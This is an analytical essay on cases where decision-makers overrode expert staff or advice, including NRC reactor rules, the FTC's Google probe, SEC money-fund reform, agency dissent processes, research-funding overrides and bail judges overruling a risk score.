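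The larger change was in the estimated chance of an accident. In 2012 the staff had taken a generic figure for the frequency of core damage from earlier studies. For the new paper they modelled the sequence of failures that could follow a long loss of power, including earthquakes, equipment breakdowns and operators' mistakes. They also took account of the portable pumps and generators that plants had bought since Fukushima, and arrived at a lower frequency. After testing how much this result depended on their assumptions, the staff became more confident in it, which weakened their 2012 argument that uncertainty justified the filters.

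The alternative to a filter had improved too. To comply with the 2013 order, the industry planned to add a way to pump water into the containment from outside during a meltdown. The staff's simulations showed that this would keep molten fuel from melting through the containment wall in a wide range of accidents. It would also allow operators to vent through a pool of water that traps much of the radioactive material, leaving less for a filter to catch.

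The reversal therefore supports the commissioners, but less than it may seem to. Korsnick's argument about cooling the fuel held up well, as did the advisory committee's preference for a broader approach. But the commissioners had voted to keep studying filters, so the new analysis mainly shows that waiting was sensible. The staff were also comparing filters with a better alternative than the plants had in 2012, partly because of the order the commissioners had issued. They may also have adjusted their view to suit the commissioners, since the paper lists "recent Commission decisions" among the reasons to look again at the factors that had once favoured filters.

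The staff still expected filters to reduce land contamination and economic damage after an accident. They dropped the recommendation because the health risk was already below the safety goal, which doesn't cover the abandonment of towns. Macfarlane did consider it, and said that driving through deserted villages near Fukushima had influenced her vote.

The result therefore depends heavily on the estimated cost of an accident. According to Beyond Nuclear, the NRC had put the cost of a Fukushima-type accident at one Pennsylvania reactor at $6 billion, and a National Research Council committee concluded in July 2014 that it would be more than $200 billion. For a plant with 25 years left to run and a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident each year, the NRC's usual benchmark for core damage, the expected loss would be $15 million on the lower figure and $500 million on the higher one. A filter costing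 $40 million, the top of the range the industry gave, could not pay for itself on the lower figure, but on the higher one it would do so by preventing less than a tenth of the damage.

At 1 in 100,000 a year, the expected loss on the higher figure falls to $50 million, and the filter would have to prevent four-fifths of the damage. So the staff's new frequency estimate could have changed the answer even for someone who cared a lot about land. The 2015 paper did not settle whether it should have, because its test was about health.

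The commissioners overruled the staff again. The staff no longer wanted filters, but they planned a rule that would write the 2013 order into the regulations, including the ability to add water. They expected this to cost very little, since plants were already doing it. In August 2015 the commissioners voted 3–1 not to put the filter question out for public comment, according to a statement by Senator Edward Markey in Three Mile Island Alert's *Markey* (2015). Jeff Baran dissented. The commission left the order in place and dropped the rule. *Technical Basis for the Containment Protection and Release Reduction Rulemaking* (Barr, Basu and colleagues, 2018) presents the staff's technical work as a study for a "potential" rulemaking.

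No American reactor has melted down since 2013, but that is almost no evidence about whether reactors need filters. If each of 31 reactors had a 1 in 10,000 chance of melting down each year, there would still be about a 96% chance of no meltdowns in 13 years.

### Floods and earthquakes, 2019

After Fukushima the NRC also told plants to recalculate the worst floods and earthquakes they might face. Many of the new estimates exceeded what the plants had been built to withstand. In December 2016 the staff sent the commissioners a draft rule that would have required plants to protect their emergency equipment against the recalculated hazards.

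In January 2019 the commissioners voted 3–2 to remove that requirement. Svinicki, by then chairman, Annie Caputo and David Wright formed the majority, and Baran and Stephen Burns dissented. The final rule still required plants to keep portable equipment and trained people ready for a long loss of power, but they had to protect the equipment only against the original hazards. Most plants had two years and 30 days to comply, according to the Southeast Compact Commission's *NRC to Issue Final Rule for Mitigating Severe Events at U.S. Reactors*.

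The majority did not dispute the new hazard figures. They held that the NRC was already dealing with the hazards plant by plant, and that the staff had not justified a general requirement under the agency's rules for imposing new costs on existing reactors. Baran thought it made no sense to calculate the real hazards and then let plants prepare for outdated ones. The factual question between them was whether plant-by-plant reviews would identify every site with vulnerable equipment.

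An answer may take decades. If each of roughly 55 sites had a 1 in 1,000 chance a year of a flood or earthquake worse than its original design allowed for, there would be about a two-in-three chance of seeing none in seven years. Even a single event might not settle much. In August 2011 an earthquake shook the North Anna plant in Virginia harder than its design assumed, but the plant came through with little damage. This shows that designers can underestimate a hazard, and also that plants can be stronger than their design requires.

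These NRC votes all favored looser regulation, and critics see a pattern. Senator Markey's office compiled a list of votes from 2009 to 2012 in which commissioners went against their technical experts. In at least four, they plainly rejected staff advice. A proposal to extend a tracking system for radioactive sources failed on a 2–2 tie. Commissioners also refused to require security screening at reactor construction sites, to add a measure of radioactive leaks to plant inspections, and to treat all the post-Fukushima upgrades as mandatory for adequate protection.

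The list is incomplete by its own account, and its compilers were looking for votes against safety measures, so it can't show how often the NRC was stricter than its staff. It also includes votes in which the commissioners agreed with the staff. In March 2011 they backed the staff against the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, and in May 2012 they granted the staff's request to extend the licence of the Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts. Counting these votes as overrides would mean counting disagreements with Gregory Jaczko, the chairman at the time, who was usually the lone dissenter.

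### The Google memos

The FTC's investigation of Google is probably the best-known case of a commission supposedly ignoring its staff. In August 2012 lawyers in its Bureau of Competition wrote a 160-page memo recommending a lawsuit. In January 2013 the five commissioners voted unanimously to close the main part of the investigation, and Google made some voluntary promises. The FTC accidentally released part of the memo to the Wall Street Journal, which reported on it in 2015. In August 2024 a federal judge, Amit Mehta, ruled that Google had broken the law to protect its monopoly in search, and many commentators concluded that the FTC's lawyers had been right.

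According to the Journal, the lawyers wanted to challenge three practices. Google copied content such as reviews from rival sites to improve its own services, restricted advertisers' ability to manage campaigns on Google and rival search engines together, and signed contracts that limited the ability of websites carrying its search results or ads to use competitors. The lawyers did not recommend suing over the complaint that had attracted the most attention, that Google ranked its own shopping and travel services above its rivals'. They thought Google had strong arguments that this helped users.

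Mehta's ruling was instead about the billions of dollars Google paid Apple, other browser makers, phone manufacturers and mobile carriers to make its search engine the default.

| Google's conduct | Lawyers' advice in 2012 | What courts later decided |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking its own services above rivals' | Do not sue | Mehta dismissed the claim in 2023; the EU's highest court upheld a fine in 2024 |
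| Copying rivals' content | Sue | Not an issue in the 2024 ruling |
| Restricting advertisers' use of rival platforms | Sue | Mehta rejected a related claim in 2024 |
| Exclusive contracts with websites | Sue | An EU court annulled a fine for similar contracts in 2024 |
| Paying to be the default on phones and browsers | Not among the three practices | Mehta found it unlawful in 2024 |

The lawyers' record on the specific practices is poor. The claim about advertisers that Mehta rejected was not identical to theirs, since it concerned a Google tool that supported Microsoft's ads less fully than Google's. The EU court annulled the fine over website contracts because regulators had not properly considered how long the contracts lasted, so the contracts may still have been harmful. But neither ruling supports the view that the FTC would have won in 2013.

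The lawyers did better on the economics. They believed that Google had a monopoly and that exclusive contracts could keep rivals from getting the volume of searches they needed to improve. Mehta accepted both ideas, though the contracts in his case were much larger. The Justice Department also had eight more years of evidence when it sued, so his ruling can't show whether a judge would have reached the same view of Google in 2013. Google appealed.

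The FTC's staff was divided over whether to sue Google. Economists in its Bureau of Economics wrote their own memo opposing a lawsuit because they doubted that Google's restrictions had harmed competitors enough. Their opposition became widely known when Politico published the documents in 2021. Politico found that the staff's predictions had proved inaccurate. The staff had expected people to keep searching mainly on computers, and thought that companies such as Microsoft, Mozilla or Amazon might become serious competitors in smartphone software. Most searches now happen on phones, and nearly all American phones run Apple's or Google's software.

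These are the clearest factual errors in the case, and they concern the contracts that Mehta later found unlawful. The economists made them in advice that the commissioners followed. Nothing in the public record suggests that the commissioners had a different view of phones, so the errors were the whole agency's, like the Fed's 2021 inflation forecasts.

The commissioners rejected only part of the lawyers' advice. Three commissioners said in 2015 that the decision on search ranking had followed the advice of the lawyers, the economists and the general counsel's office. On copying and the advertising restrictions, the lawyers wanted a lawsuit, but the commission accepted Google's promise to change its behaviour for five years. Commissioner J. Thomas Rosch objected to relying on a promise instead of a formal order. The commissioners fully overruled the lawyers only on the website contracts,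 which Google's promises did not address.

### Money funds, 2012 and 2020

A money market fund takes cash from companies and households, lends it for short periods, and lets them withdraw it at any time. Until 2016 nearly all such funds in the United States kept their share price at $1, even if their loans had lost a little value. An investor who suspected losses had good reason to leave early at the full dollar, since the remaining investors would bear the losses. In September 2008 the bankruptcy of Lehman Brothers pushed the Reserve Primary Fund's share price down to 97 cents. Investors withdrew about $300 billion from similar funds within a week, and the Treasury had to guarantee the industry.

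The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) tightened its rules on what money market funds could hold in 2010. Its chairman, Mary Schapiro, thought this was not enough, and in 2012 the staff prepared a proposal with two alternatives. Funds could let their share price float with the value of their holdings, or keep the $1 price and hold a capital buffer of up to 1% of assets. Under the second alternative, large investors who withdrew everything would have to wait 30 days for the last 3% of their money, so leaving first would no longer protect them completely.

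In August 2012 Schapiro announced that three of the five commissioners would not even support publishing the proposal for comment. Luis Aguilar, a Democrat, worried that the money would move to less regulated funds. The Republicans Daniel Gallagher and Troy Paredes doubted that either alternative would stop a run, and were more interested in letting funds restrict withdrawals during a crisis. All three wanted more analysis, which the SEC's economists supplied that November. They found that the 2010 rules had made funds safer, but that a fund with losses as large as Reserve Primary's would still have failed to pay $1 a share.

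The refusal lasted until July 2014, when the SEC, under a new chair, voted 3–2 for a compromise rule. Institutional prime funds, which lent to companies and served institutional investors, had to let their share price float. Funds could also charge a fee or suspend withdrawals if the assets they could quickly turn into cash fell below 30% of the total. Aguilar and Gallagher both voted for the rule.

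The pandemic tested the rule in March 2020, when investors withdrew about 30% of the money in publicly offered institutional prime funds, or roughly $100 billion, in two weeks. The run was faster, relative to the funds' size, than in 2008. Withdrawals slowed after the Federal Reserve began emergency lending.

The staff had been right that the funds were still prone to runs. But the funds that suffered most already had a floating price, one of the two remedies the staff had proposed in 2012, so Gallagher and Paredes had reason to doubt it would be enough. Their own preferred remedy did worse. Lei Li, Yi Li and their co-authors found in 2021 that withdrawals sped up as a fund approached the 30% limit, apparently because investors wanted to get out before the fund could restrict withdrawals. The SEC removed the link between the limit and those restrictions in 2023.

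Nobody has tested the staff's other remedy, the capital buffer with a delay on the last 3%. It might have worked better in 2020 because the delay would have made leaving early less attractive whether or not a fund was near a limit. The buffer would have mattered less, since investors feared not getting their cash quickly and the funds had not suffered large losses.

Floating prices may have helped indirectly, by making prime funds much smaller before the run came. Before the 2014 rule took effect in 2016, investors moved more than $1 trillion from prime funds to funds that hold government debt, which people tend to trust in a crisis. If the SEC had adopted the staff's proposal in 2012, investors might have made the same move two years sooner. There was no run in those two years, so the commissioners' delay seems to have done little damage.

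### Crib bumpers, where commissioners were stricter

The decision-makers were more lenient than their advisers in all these cases except the 2014 rule on money funds, which the commissioners and staff eventually worked out together. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, which regulates household goods, was stricter than its staff on crib bumpers, the padded strips tied around the inside of a crib. A baby can suffocate with its face against the padding.

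The trade association for makers of baby products asked the commission in 2012 for a safety standard that would separate acceptable bumpers from dangerous ones. In 2016 the staff reported on 107 deaths since 1990 in cots with bumpers. In many of them the baby had also been lying on its front or near pillows and blankets, and the staff did not recommend a ban. That November the commission told the staff to start writing a mandatory rule anyway, and three of the five commissioners publicly urged parents not to use padded bumpers.

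This was a milder override than the NRC's refusal to order filters, because the commission only began writing a rule. Its 2020 proposal would have set requirements for bumpers without banning all of them. Congress banned padded bumpers outright in 2022.

The factual dispute was about how many of the deaths the bumpers had caused. In 2016, N. J. Scheers, who had once managed the commission's work on infant suffocation, published a study with two colleagues that attributed 48 suffocation deaths from 1985 to 2012 to bumpers. The bumper alone was responsible for about two-thirds of these. In the rest, the baby was wedged between the bumper and something else, such as a pillow. The study supports the commissioners, although reports of such deaths vary greatly in detail and researchers have to judge the cause from what a coroner wrote.

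The ban is unlikely to provide a better test. The study counted 23 deaths from 2006 to 2012, or about three a year, while about 3,500 American babies die suddenly and unexpectedly each year. Chance alone can move that total by 60 or more from one year to the next, so even if the ban saves every baby the commissioners were worried about, the effect will be too small to detect in the national figures.

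## What technical staff report about being overruled

Most disagreements between officials and their staff never reach a voting record or a newspaper. Several organisations have surveyed staff to find out how common these disagreements are, with response rates ranging from 17% to 72%.

| Staff surveyed | When | Number asked | Share who answered | One result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA drug reviewers, by the FDA's drug centre | 2000 | 188 | 72% | A third did not feel comfortable expressing differing opinions |
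| FDA drug reviewers, by the health department's inspector general | 2002 | about 846 | 47% | 18% had felt pressure to approve a drug despite reservations |
| FDA scientists, by the Union of Concerned Scientists | 2006 | 5,918 | about 17% | 18% said someone had asked them to leave out or change findings |
| Aviation safety staff, by the research organisation Mitre | 2019–20 | 7,100 | about 25% | 39% thought industry had an appropriate level of influence |

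The best-documented survey is in the HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA's Review Process for New Drug Applications* (2003). Of the 401 reviewers it covers, 18% had felt pressure to approve a drug, or recommend approval, despite reservations about its safety, efficacy or quality, and 21% said their workplace allowed differing scientific opinions to a small extent or not at all. The inspector general thought deadlines were a large part of the reason. The FDA aimed to decide most of its urgent applications within six months, which 58% of the reviewers thought too short, and a reviewer who starts a dispute slows everyone down.

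Of the same reviewers, 78% were confident in the agency's decisions about whether drugs worked, and 64% in its decisions about safety. The campaign group PEER emphasised the other 36%, who were at best somewhat confident that final decisions adequately assessed safety. Only 17% thought the FDA had adequate procedures for scientific disagreements, according to MDedge, a medical news site.

PEER ran the 2006 survey with an advocacy group, the Union of Concerned Scientists, whose *Survey* (2008) describes the 38 questions. Almost 1,000 people replied. The most quoted question was whether anyone had asked them, "for non-scientific reasons, to inappropriately exclude or alter technical information" or their conclusions in an FDA scientific document. The Union of Concerned Scientists reported that 18% had received such a request. But according to Pharm Exec, two-thirds answered never and another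 18% said the question did not apply to them, which leaves about 15%. The group probably excluded those who said it did not apply, since 15 is 18% of the remaining 82.

The FDA called the survey highly unscientific and complained of leading questions. The complaint has some force here, because a scientist who answers yes has to agree both that someone made the request and that it was improper. The Union of Concerned Scientists asked 7,043 FDA scientists many of the same questions in 2011 (*Voices of Scientists at the FDA*). Comparing the two years is risky when most people don't reply, because a different minority may have answered each time.

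The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) commissioned its survey after two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. FlightGlobal reported that Mitre, which ran the survey, also interviewed 17 executives and labour leaders and held focus groups. Many employees told Mitre that companies would go over their heads to senior managers or Congress if the employees seemed to be in the way, and that this led to decisions friendlier to the companies, according to Lincoln Daily News' *FAA employees report industry pressure* (2020). Of those surveyed, 39% thought industry's influence was appropriate, according to Bloomberg News' *FAA safety specialists say agency managers have pro-Boeing bias* (2020).

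The most relevant questions in a 1998 survey of Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff were about the agency's formal channel for dissent. Of the staff, 31% believed the process worked properly and 39% were satisfied with it. The agency's general standing with its staff has since fallen. It ranked first among medium-sized federal agencies as a place to work from 2007 to 2010 and 23rd of 26 in 2023, according to *Improving Nuclear Regulatory Commission Organizational Culture* (Lutz and Cole, 2025). That ranking reflects pay, managers and much else, so it is weak evidence about overrides.

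### What the percentages leave out

These figures are rough even as counts of people who feel pressured. The true share could be anywhere from 9%, if none of the 445 reviewers who did not answer the inspector general's survey had felt pressure, to 61%, if all of them had. Neither extreme is likely. Staff with a grievance may be more likely to answer, but the inspector general suspected that some reviewers stayed silent because they doubted the survey was anonymous.

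A yes also doesn't show how often a reviewer felt pressure. If each reviewer had worked on 20 applications and had a 1% chance of feeling pressure on each, about 18% of reviewers would answer yes.

The inspector general asked only about pressure to approve, so a reviewer could not report in their answers that superiors had rejected a drug that the reviewer favoured. Asking the same question of the vaccine staff whom Vinay Prasad overruled in 2025 would not have revealed the dispute.

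None of the surveys can show whether the staff were right. The HHS Office of Inspector General did not examine the scientific merit of the FDA's decisions, and an anonymous report of pressure over an unnamed drug can't be checked against the drug's later record. Similarly, the FAA survey doesn't show that managers had overruled a correct warning about the cause of two earlier airliner crashes, even though staff reported pressure from industry. Many of the FAA's engineers did not know how powerful Boeing had made the flight-control software that pushed the planes' noses down, so they could not have objected to it.

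### Filing a dissent at the NRC

A formal dissent is more useful evidence than a survey answer because it identifies the decision and gives reasons. At the NRC, any employee or contractor can file a differing professional opinion (DPO) against a position the agency has adopted. A separate process, non-concurrence, covers draft documents. The NRC (2023) expects people to talk to their managers first. If that fails, they fill in a form stating the agency's position, why they think it is wrong, what could happen if the agency keeps it, and whom they would like on the review panel.

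| Step | Who is responsible | Goal in business days |
|---|---|---|
| Check that the dissent qualifies | Programme manager, with the head of the Office of Enforcement | 10 |
| Try to settle it informally | Programme manager, dissenter and deciding official | 10 |
| Choose a panel | Programme manager, with the dissenter and officials | 10 |
| Review the dissent and write a report | Panel, normally of three | 75 |
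| Decide | Head of the responsible office or region, or a deputy | 30 |

These goals add up to 135 business days, or a little over six months. One panel member normally comes from the dissenter's list. The chair is a senior manager or adviser, usually from another office. As far as possible, the members should not have helped to form the disputed position. The panel agrees on a summary of the issues with the dissenter and is not supposed to consider the dissenter's motives.

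The panel's report does not bind the official who decides, and that official normally runs the office that produced the disputed document. An employee who loses can appeal within 15 business days to the executive director for operations, the NRC's most senior staff manager, or to the commissioners if the office reports directly to them. Contractors can't appeal. The goal for deciding an appeal is another 77 business days, so a case that is appealed should take almost eleven months in total. Anyone who files a DPO must still carry out the decision they object to.

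Dissenters say on the form whether they want the agency to consider publishing the file, and managers then check it for sensitive material. The agency summarizes public cases in a weekly report and keeps summaries of the others internal. Publication can be slow. NRC's *DPO-2008-001* (2010), about how the agency planned to close a long-running safety issue, has a 2008 case number and includes memos from the summer of 2009, but the agency released it in June 2010.

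Few employees of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) use its process for filing dissents. A 2020 NRC poster charts the number of filings each year on a scale that stops at ten, at an agency with almost 3,000 employees. The NRC does not appear to publish how many dissents it has upheld in whole or in part.

Filers' views of the process are clearer, at least for its earlier years. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Review of NRC's Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program* (2000) drew on interviews with 27 people who had used the program. Only nine believed the agency had directly addressed their issue, but 18 said they would file again and three said they never would. Many staff thought that filing would damage their careers. One former employee said that a panel member in his case had to check the accuracy of that member's own earlier calculations.

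The NRC has since rewritten the rules, partly in response to *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018), which collected more than 400 complaints and worries about the agency's two dissent processes. Dissenters mostly worried that the process did not work, while the officials who decided the cases were mostly concerned about the staff time it took. Lutz and Cole describe a 2025 workshop where former commissioners, managers and staff wanted faster decisions and more ways to settle a dispute without escalating it.

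### Disputes at the FDA

The FDA's formal channel for scientific disputes is Scientific Dispute Resolution, which the agency set out in 2009 and updated in 2021, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *FDA Staff and Leadership Disagreements and the Role of the AdComm*. Only a written filing can start a formal dispute. Each centre handles its own disputes first, and the agency's list of good practices is optional, so no single timetable applies.

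A dissenter who is still unhappy can appeal beyond the centre. Ellis Unger did this over eteplirsen in 2016. A board under the FDA's acting chief scientist reviewed the dispute and advised the commissioner, who ruled about two months after the appeal. Outsiders know so much about that case because the agency published the file with the approval.

The FDA also seems not to publish counts of disputes or their results. The health department's inspector general found one documented disagreement in the files of the 15 new drugs the drug centre approved in the 2001 financial year. For 2011 to 2015, Eadie and colleagues found that reviewers disagreed over 42 of 174 drugs. The two studies may have counted different things, but reviewers evidently disagree far more often than they start formal disputes. Harrison writes that FDA officials who decide against a recommendation must explain why in a memo.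 The rule evidently has gaps, since Tracy Beth Høeg left no such explanation when she blocked Tzield.

### A dissent about cracked tubes

Joram Hopenfeld, an engineer at the NRC, waited about nine years for a full hearing of his dissent on cracked steam generator tubes. In many reactors, hot radioactive water flows through thousands of these thin metal tubes and boils clean water on the other side. The tubes crack with age, and in the early 1990s Hopenfeld objected to rules that let plants keep some cracked tubes in service based on an electrical test. He thought the test was a poor guide to how dangerous a crack was. If a steam pipe broke, he argued, many weakened tubes could leak at once and let radioactive water bypass the containment building.

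The inspector general's 2000 audit describes a case that closely resembles his but does not name the dissenter. An office director held on to the original filing instead of dealing with it. When a related event occurred, the dissenter filed again, and the people on the new panel had been involved in the original issue.

In February 2000 a tube failed at Indian Point 2, north of New York City. Operators shut the reactor down, and the small release of radioactive steam harmed nobody. Inspectors working for the plant's owner had missed the crack in 1997. That summer the NRC asked the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the outside panel that had doubted the Fermi 1 reactor, to review Hopenfeld's dissent. In early 2001 the committee found that several of his concerns deserved further investigation but did not think plants had to stop using the rules. Research on those concerns continued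 for years.

The accident supports Hopenfeld's general point that inspections could miss a dangerous crack. But this crack was in a U-shaped bend, and the rules he disputed were for cracks where the tubes pass through their supporting plates. Only one tube failed, whereas he feared that many would fail together. No American plant has had that kind of accident since, but this doesn't settle the dispute, because both he and the managers who disagreed with him would have expected none over a couple of decades. The committee partly upheld him, and there will probably never be a clearer ruling.

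### Could anyone score the files?

In principle, a dissent file has much of what a scored record needs, including a date, a named decision and both sides' reasons. But it lacks several other things, and nobody seems to have used the files to build such a record.

The inspector general found in 2000 that the NRC had no complete and accurate list of staff dissents, and that one headquarters office could not account for any files from before 1998. By 2018 the agency had tracking systems, but Harrison could use them to confirm only the complaints about delay, because they held no data relevant to the others. Published files are also a selection, because publication depends on whether someone is willing to file a dissent, whether the dissenter wants it made public and what managers decide when they review it.

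The files also lack probabilities. The NRC's form asks the dissenter to rate the safety significance of the issue as high, medium or low. A dissenter who writes "high" may mean a 5% chance of an accident or a 0.01% chance of a much worse one. Managers don't have to give a probability either, and the process doesn't require anyone to record later what happened.

Even with those additions, accidents are too rare to settle many of the disputes. In December 2016 one of the two emergency diesel generators at Palo Verde Unit 3, in Arizona, exploded during a test. The reactor's licence let it run for only 10 days with one out of service. *NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017) reports that the NRC extended this to 21 days and then 62, and that at least one member of staff filed a DPO. No blackout followed, but that was very likely whichever side was right about the risk. At ten filings a year or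 fewer, it would take more than 20 years to collect the 230 cases needed to tell a 3% risk from a 1% risk, and most nuclear disputes are about much smaller risks.

Scoring smaller predictions would work better. Hopenfeld and his managers could have written down how many serious cracks they expected the next inspection to miss, and they would have known the answer within a few years. FDA reviewers could likewise predict the results of trials that the agency requires after approval.

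Harrison reports that NASA, the FAA and the FDA used only staff surveys to measure how well their dissent programmes performed. Senior NRC managers largely agreed that they would keep the programmes even if no dissent ever changed a decision, because they valued giving staff a formal hearing. Harrison suggested measuring success by how well the participants had lived up to the agency's values.

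## Overrides in grants, bail and hiring, where outcomes can be counted

An engineer who dissents over the risk of a rare accident may never find out whether the warning was right. Research funders, bail judges and hiring managers go against advice far more often, and researchers can usually see within a few years how the funded projects, released defendants or hired workers turned out. The feedback is still one-sided, because no one sees how the rejected projects, detained defendants or rejected applicants would have turned out. With thousands of similar decisions, researchers can sometimes estimate those missing results.

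### Energy research that reviewers had marked down

The Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E), part of the US Department of Energy, pays for risky research that companies are unlikely to fund. Outside experts score each proposal, then a programme director recommends which to fund, and the agency's head nearly always agrees. The directors are technical experts on three-year terms, so a director who goes against the reviewers is much like an FDA centre director who goes against an advisory committee.

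*Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) studied the scores of 1,216 proposals to ARPA-E from 2009 to 2015. Typically three reviewers rated each proposal from 1 to 5 on its likely impact, technical merit, team and management plan. The paper counts a funded proposal as an override if ARPA-E would have rejected it when choosing by average score alone. One battery programme funded nine of 74 proposals, for example, so any winner that scored below the ninth-best was an override. Of 165 projects that had finished by the end of 2015, 55% were overrides. If the directors had ignored the scores altogether, the share would have been closer to 69%.

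Among proposals with the same average score, the directors tended to pick those on which the reviewers disagreed more. One enthusiastic review helped a proposal, and one hostile review did it little harm. The directors also favoured proposals that reviewers had called "creative".

Goldstein and Kearney compared results by counting publications, patent applications and signs of commercial interest, such as private investment or a new company. They adjusted for the programme, the type of organisation and the size of the initial grant.

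| Result by the end of the study | All 165 projects | Low-scored projects compared with the rest | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one publication | 45% | 5.5 points lower | 7.6 |
| At least one patent application | 42% | 2.6 points higher | 11.6 |
| Commercial interest | 32% | 3.1 points higher | 8.5 |
| Any of these | 75% | 4.2 points higher | 7.1 |

The low-scored projects did about as well as the others, but the margins of error are wide. For publications, the true difference could be from about 20 points worse to 9 points better. Projects with one unusually harsh review were 14 points less likely to lead to a patent application, which is slight evidence that the reviewers were right. However, Goldstein and Kearney ran 15 such comparisons, and one or two would probably look significant by chance.

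If the scores had predicted success and the directors had known nothing extra, the low-scored projects should have done worse. Either the directors saw strengths that the reviewers missed, or the scores didn't predict much. Goldstein and Kearney cite earlier studies of medical research grants that disagree about how well scores predict results. One found that better-scored grants led to more publications and citations, while a reanalysis of the same data found that scores were informative only near the top of the range.

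The study can't show whether the overrides improved ARPA-E's results. Every low-scored project that a director funded took the place of a high-scored one, and ARPA-E has no results for the proposals it turned down. Goldstein and Kearney could therefore compare the overrides only with projects that both the reviewers and the director had liked.

The directors also had some influence over the results. ARPA-E staff can end a project early or change its budget and timeline after it starts, as Goldstein and Kearney (2020) describe in *Know when to fold ‘em*. A director who had gone out on a limb for a project might have given it more help. And ARPA-E hopes for a few enormous successes, which could take decades to appear and which a count of early patents would miss. (Kearney is an investor with a firm that supports some companies ARPA-E has funded.)

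### Fellowships at the National Institutes of Health

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, uses a similar two-step process for its postdoctoral fellowships. Panels of outside scientists score the applications, but NIH staff and institute leaders can pass over a high-scoring applicant or choose a lower-scoring one. The economists Donna Ginther and Misty Heggeness compared the judgement of the panels with that of the officials. Unlike Goldstein and Kearney, they could examine the later records of applicants whom officials passed over, because a young scientist who misses out on a fellowship can still publish papers and win grants.

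Ginther and Heggeness concluded that peer review "more closely predicts high-quality science and future research independence" than officials' discretion does, according to the University of Kansas' *Peer review process best method to determine scientific funding, study finds* (2020). Winning a fellowship probably helps a career, which would make the officials' choices look better than they were, so the money is unlikely to explain this result.

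The NIH result still doesn't prove that the officials misjudged the applicants. They may have chosen a weaker candidate to support a neglected field, which would be a decision about priorities. The result is better evidence than ARPA-E's about who predicts better, because outcomes are known for both the applicants the officials chose and those they passed over. But it concerns the promise of individual scientists, where a safe choice is often a good one, while ARPA-E directors were looking for long shots.

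### Bail judges and a risk score

After an arrest, an American judge usually decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 of these decisions by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The law there allowed judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again, so it is easier to tell who was right than in most overrides.

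For each defendant, judges received a report with two risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain. The scores came from a simple points system based on factors such as age, past convictions and current charges. The judges overrode the recommendation in 18% of cases, releasing 54% of the defendants the algorithm would have detained and detaining 12% of those it would have released. They generally decided from the report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes.

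To separate disagreements about risk from differences in threshold, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 85% of defendants, the algorithm would release the 85% with the lowest risk scores. A judge who differed from the algorithm only in threshold would have the same rate of misconduct (missed court dates or new arrests), so any gap must come from ranking the defendants differently.

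The harder problem was that the algorithm's 85% would include some people whom the judge had kept in jail, so there was no record of how they would have behaved if released. The researchers estimated this from the records of more lenient judges. The time of the arrest mostly decided which judge a defendant got, so the judges saw similar mixes of people. If one judge released everyone below a certain risk score, that judge's results would show the misconduct rate for the whole group. Where no judge did, the researchers plotted each judge's misconduct rate against their release rate, drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100%. They repeated this for a range of risk scores.

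Without the extrapolation, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on what one assumed about the people in jail.

After allowing for luck, an estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, with a standard error of 6 points. On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. The other 10%, which would be about six judges, did better than the algorithm. The researchers could not reliably tell which judges belonged in which group, because even the average judge's roughly 610 cases, with about 110 overrides, were too few.

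The most startling estimate is that 69% of the judges did worse than they would have done by choosing at random. This is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 points. It depends on the estimate that 14.7% of all defendants would have misbehaved if the court had released everyone, compared with 15.9% of those whom judges actually released. Since judges released 83% of defendants, the two figures imply a misconduct rate of only about 9% for the people they kept in jail. The margin of error is wide enough that the true rate could be the same in both groups, but even that would mean that the judges had not picked out the riskier people. (Releasing everyone would lower the rate but not the number of offences, which would rise from about 13 to 15 for every 100 defendants.)

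The judges may also have cared about things that the main measure left out, so Angelova and colleagues repeated the analysis counting only violent arrests, and again weighting each type of misconduct by its cost to society. With the cost weighting, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. Racial fairness doesn't explain the result either, because the more accurate judges also tended to have smaller racial gaps in their release decisions.

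### What the better judges did differently

Judges who did well compared with the algorithm in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half too, which would be unlikely if the differences were just luck. Their backgrounds were little help in predicting who would do well. Years of experience, political party, a law degree and time as a prosecutor made no clear difference. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, but this was the only clear result among eight characteristics and could be due to chance.

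The better group includes every judge for whom the researchers were less than 90% sure that the algorithm was more accurate, so it may include some who were less accurate than the algorithm. Still, its members' misconduct rate was on average 1.5 points lower than the algorithm's, and the other judges' was 3.5 points higher.

Both groups of judges used the information in the algorithm in almost the same way. They overrode it about as often and at the same levels of risk, so the better judges did not succeed by saving their overrides for close calls. The researchers then modeled each group's habits by using the same facts as the algorithm to predict whom the judges would release. The two models did about equally well, and slightly worse than the algorithm. The better judges outperformed the model of their own habits, but the weaker judges did worse than they would have by applying their usual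 habits mechanically to every case.

Most of the difference therefore seems to come from facts the algorithm didn't have. The report also mentioned, for example, whether the defendant was homeless or had a telephone, and whether court staff had noted a threat to a witness. The weaker judges were harder on people with no telephone or with an address in another state, although neither fact predicted much.

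The two groups also set different conditions for defendants with the same risk score:

| Condition | Better judges compared with weaker ones |
|---|---|
| Cash bail | 9.9 points less often |
| Supervision before trial | 12.8 points more often |
| Drug or alcohol conditions, such as treatment | 9.3 points more often |
| No contact with a victim | 7.2 points more often |

Cash bail requires a judge to guess what a defendant can afford, and the report had no information about money. The weaker judges did particularly badly when they set cash bail. But if other conditions, such as treatment or supervision, prevent misconduct, some of the better judges' advantage came from changing defendants' behavior rather than from predicting it more accurately.

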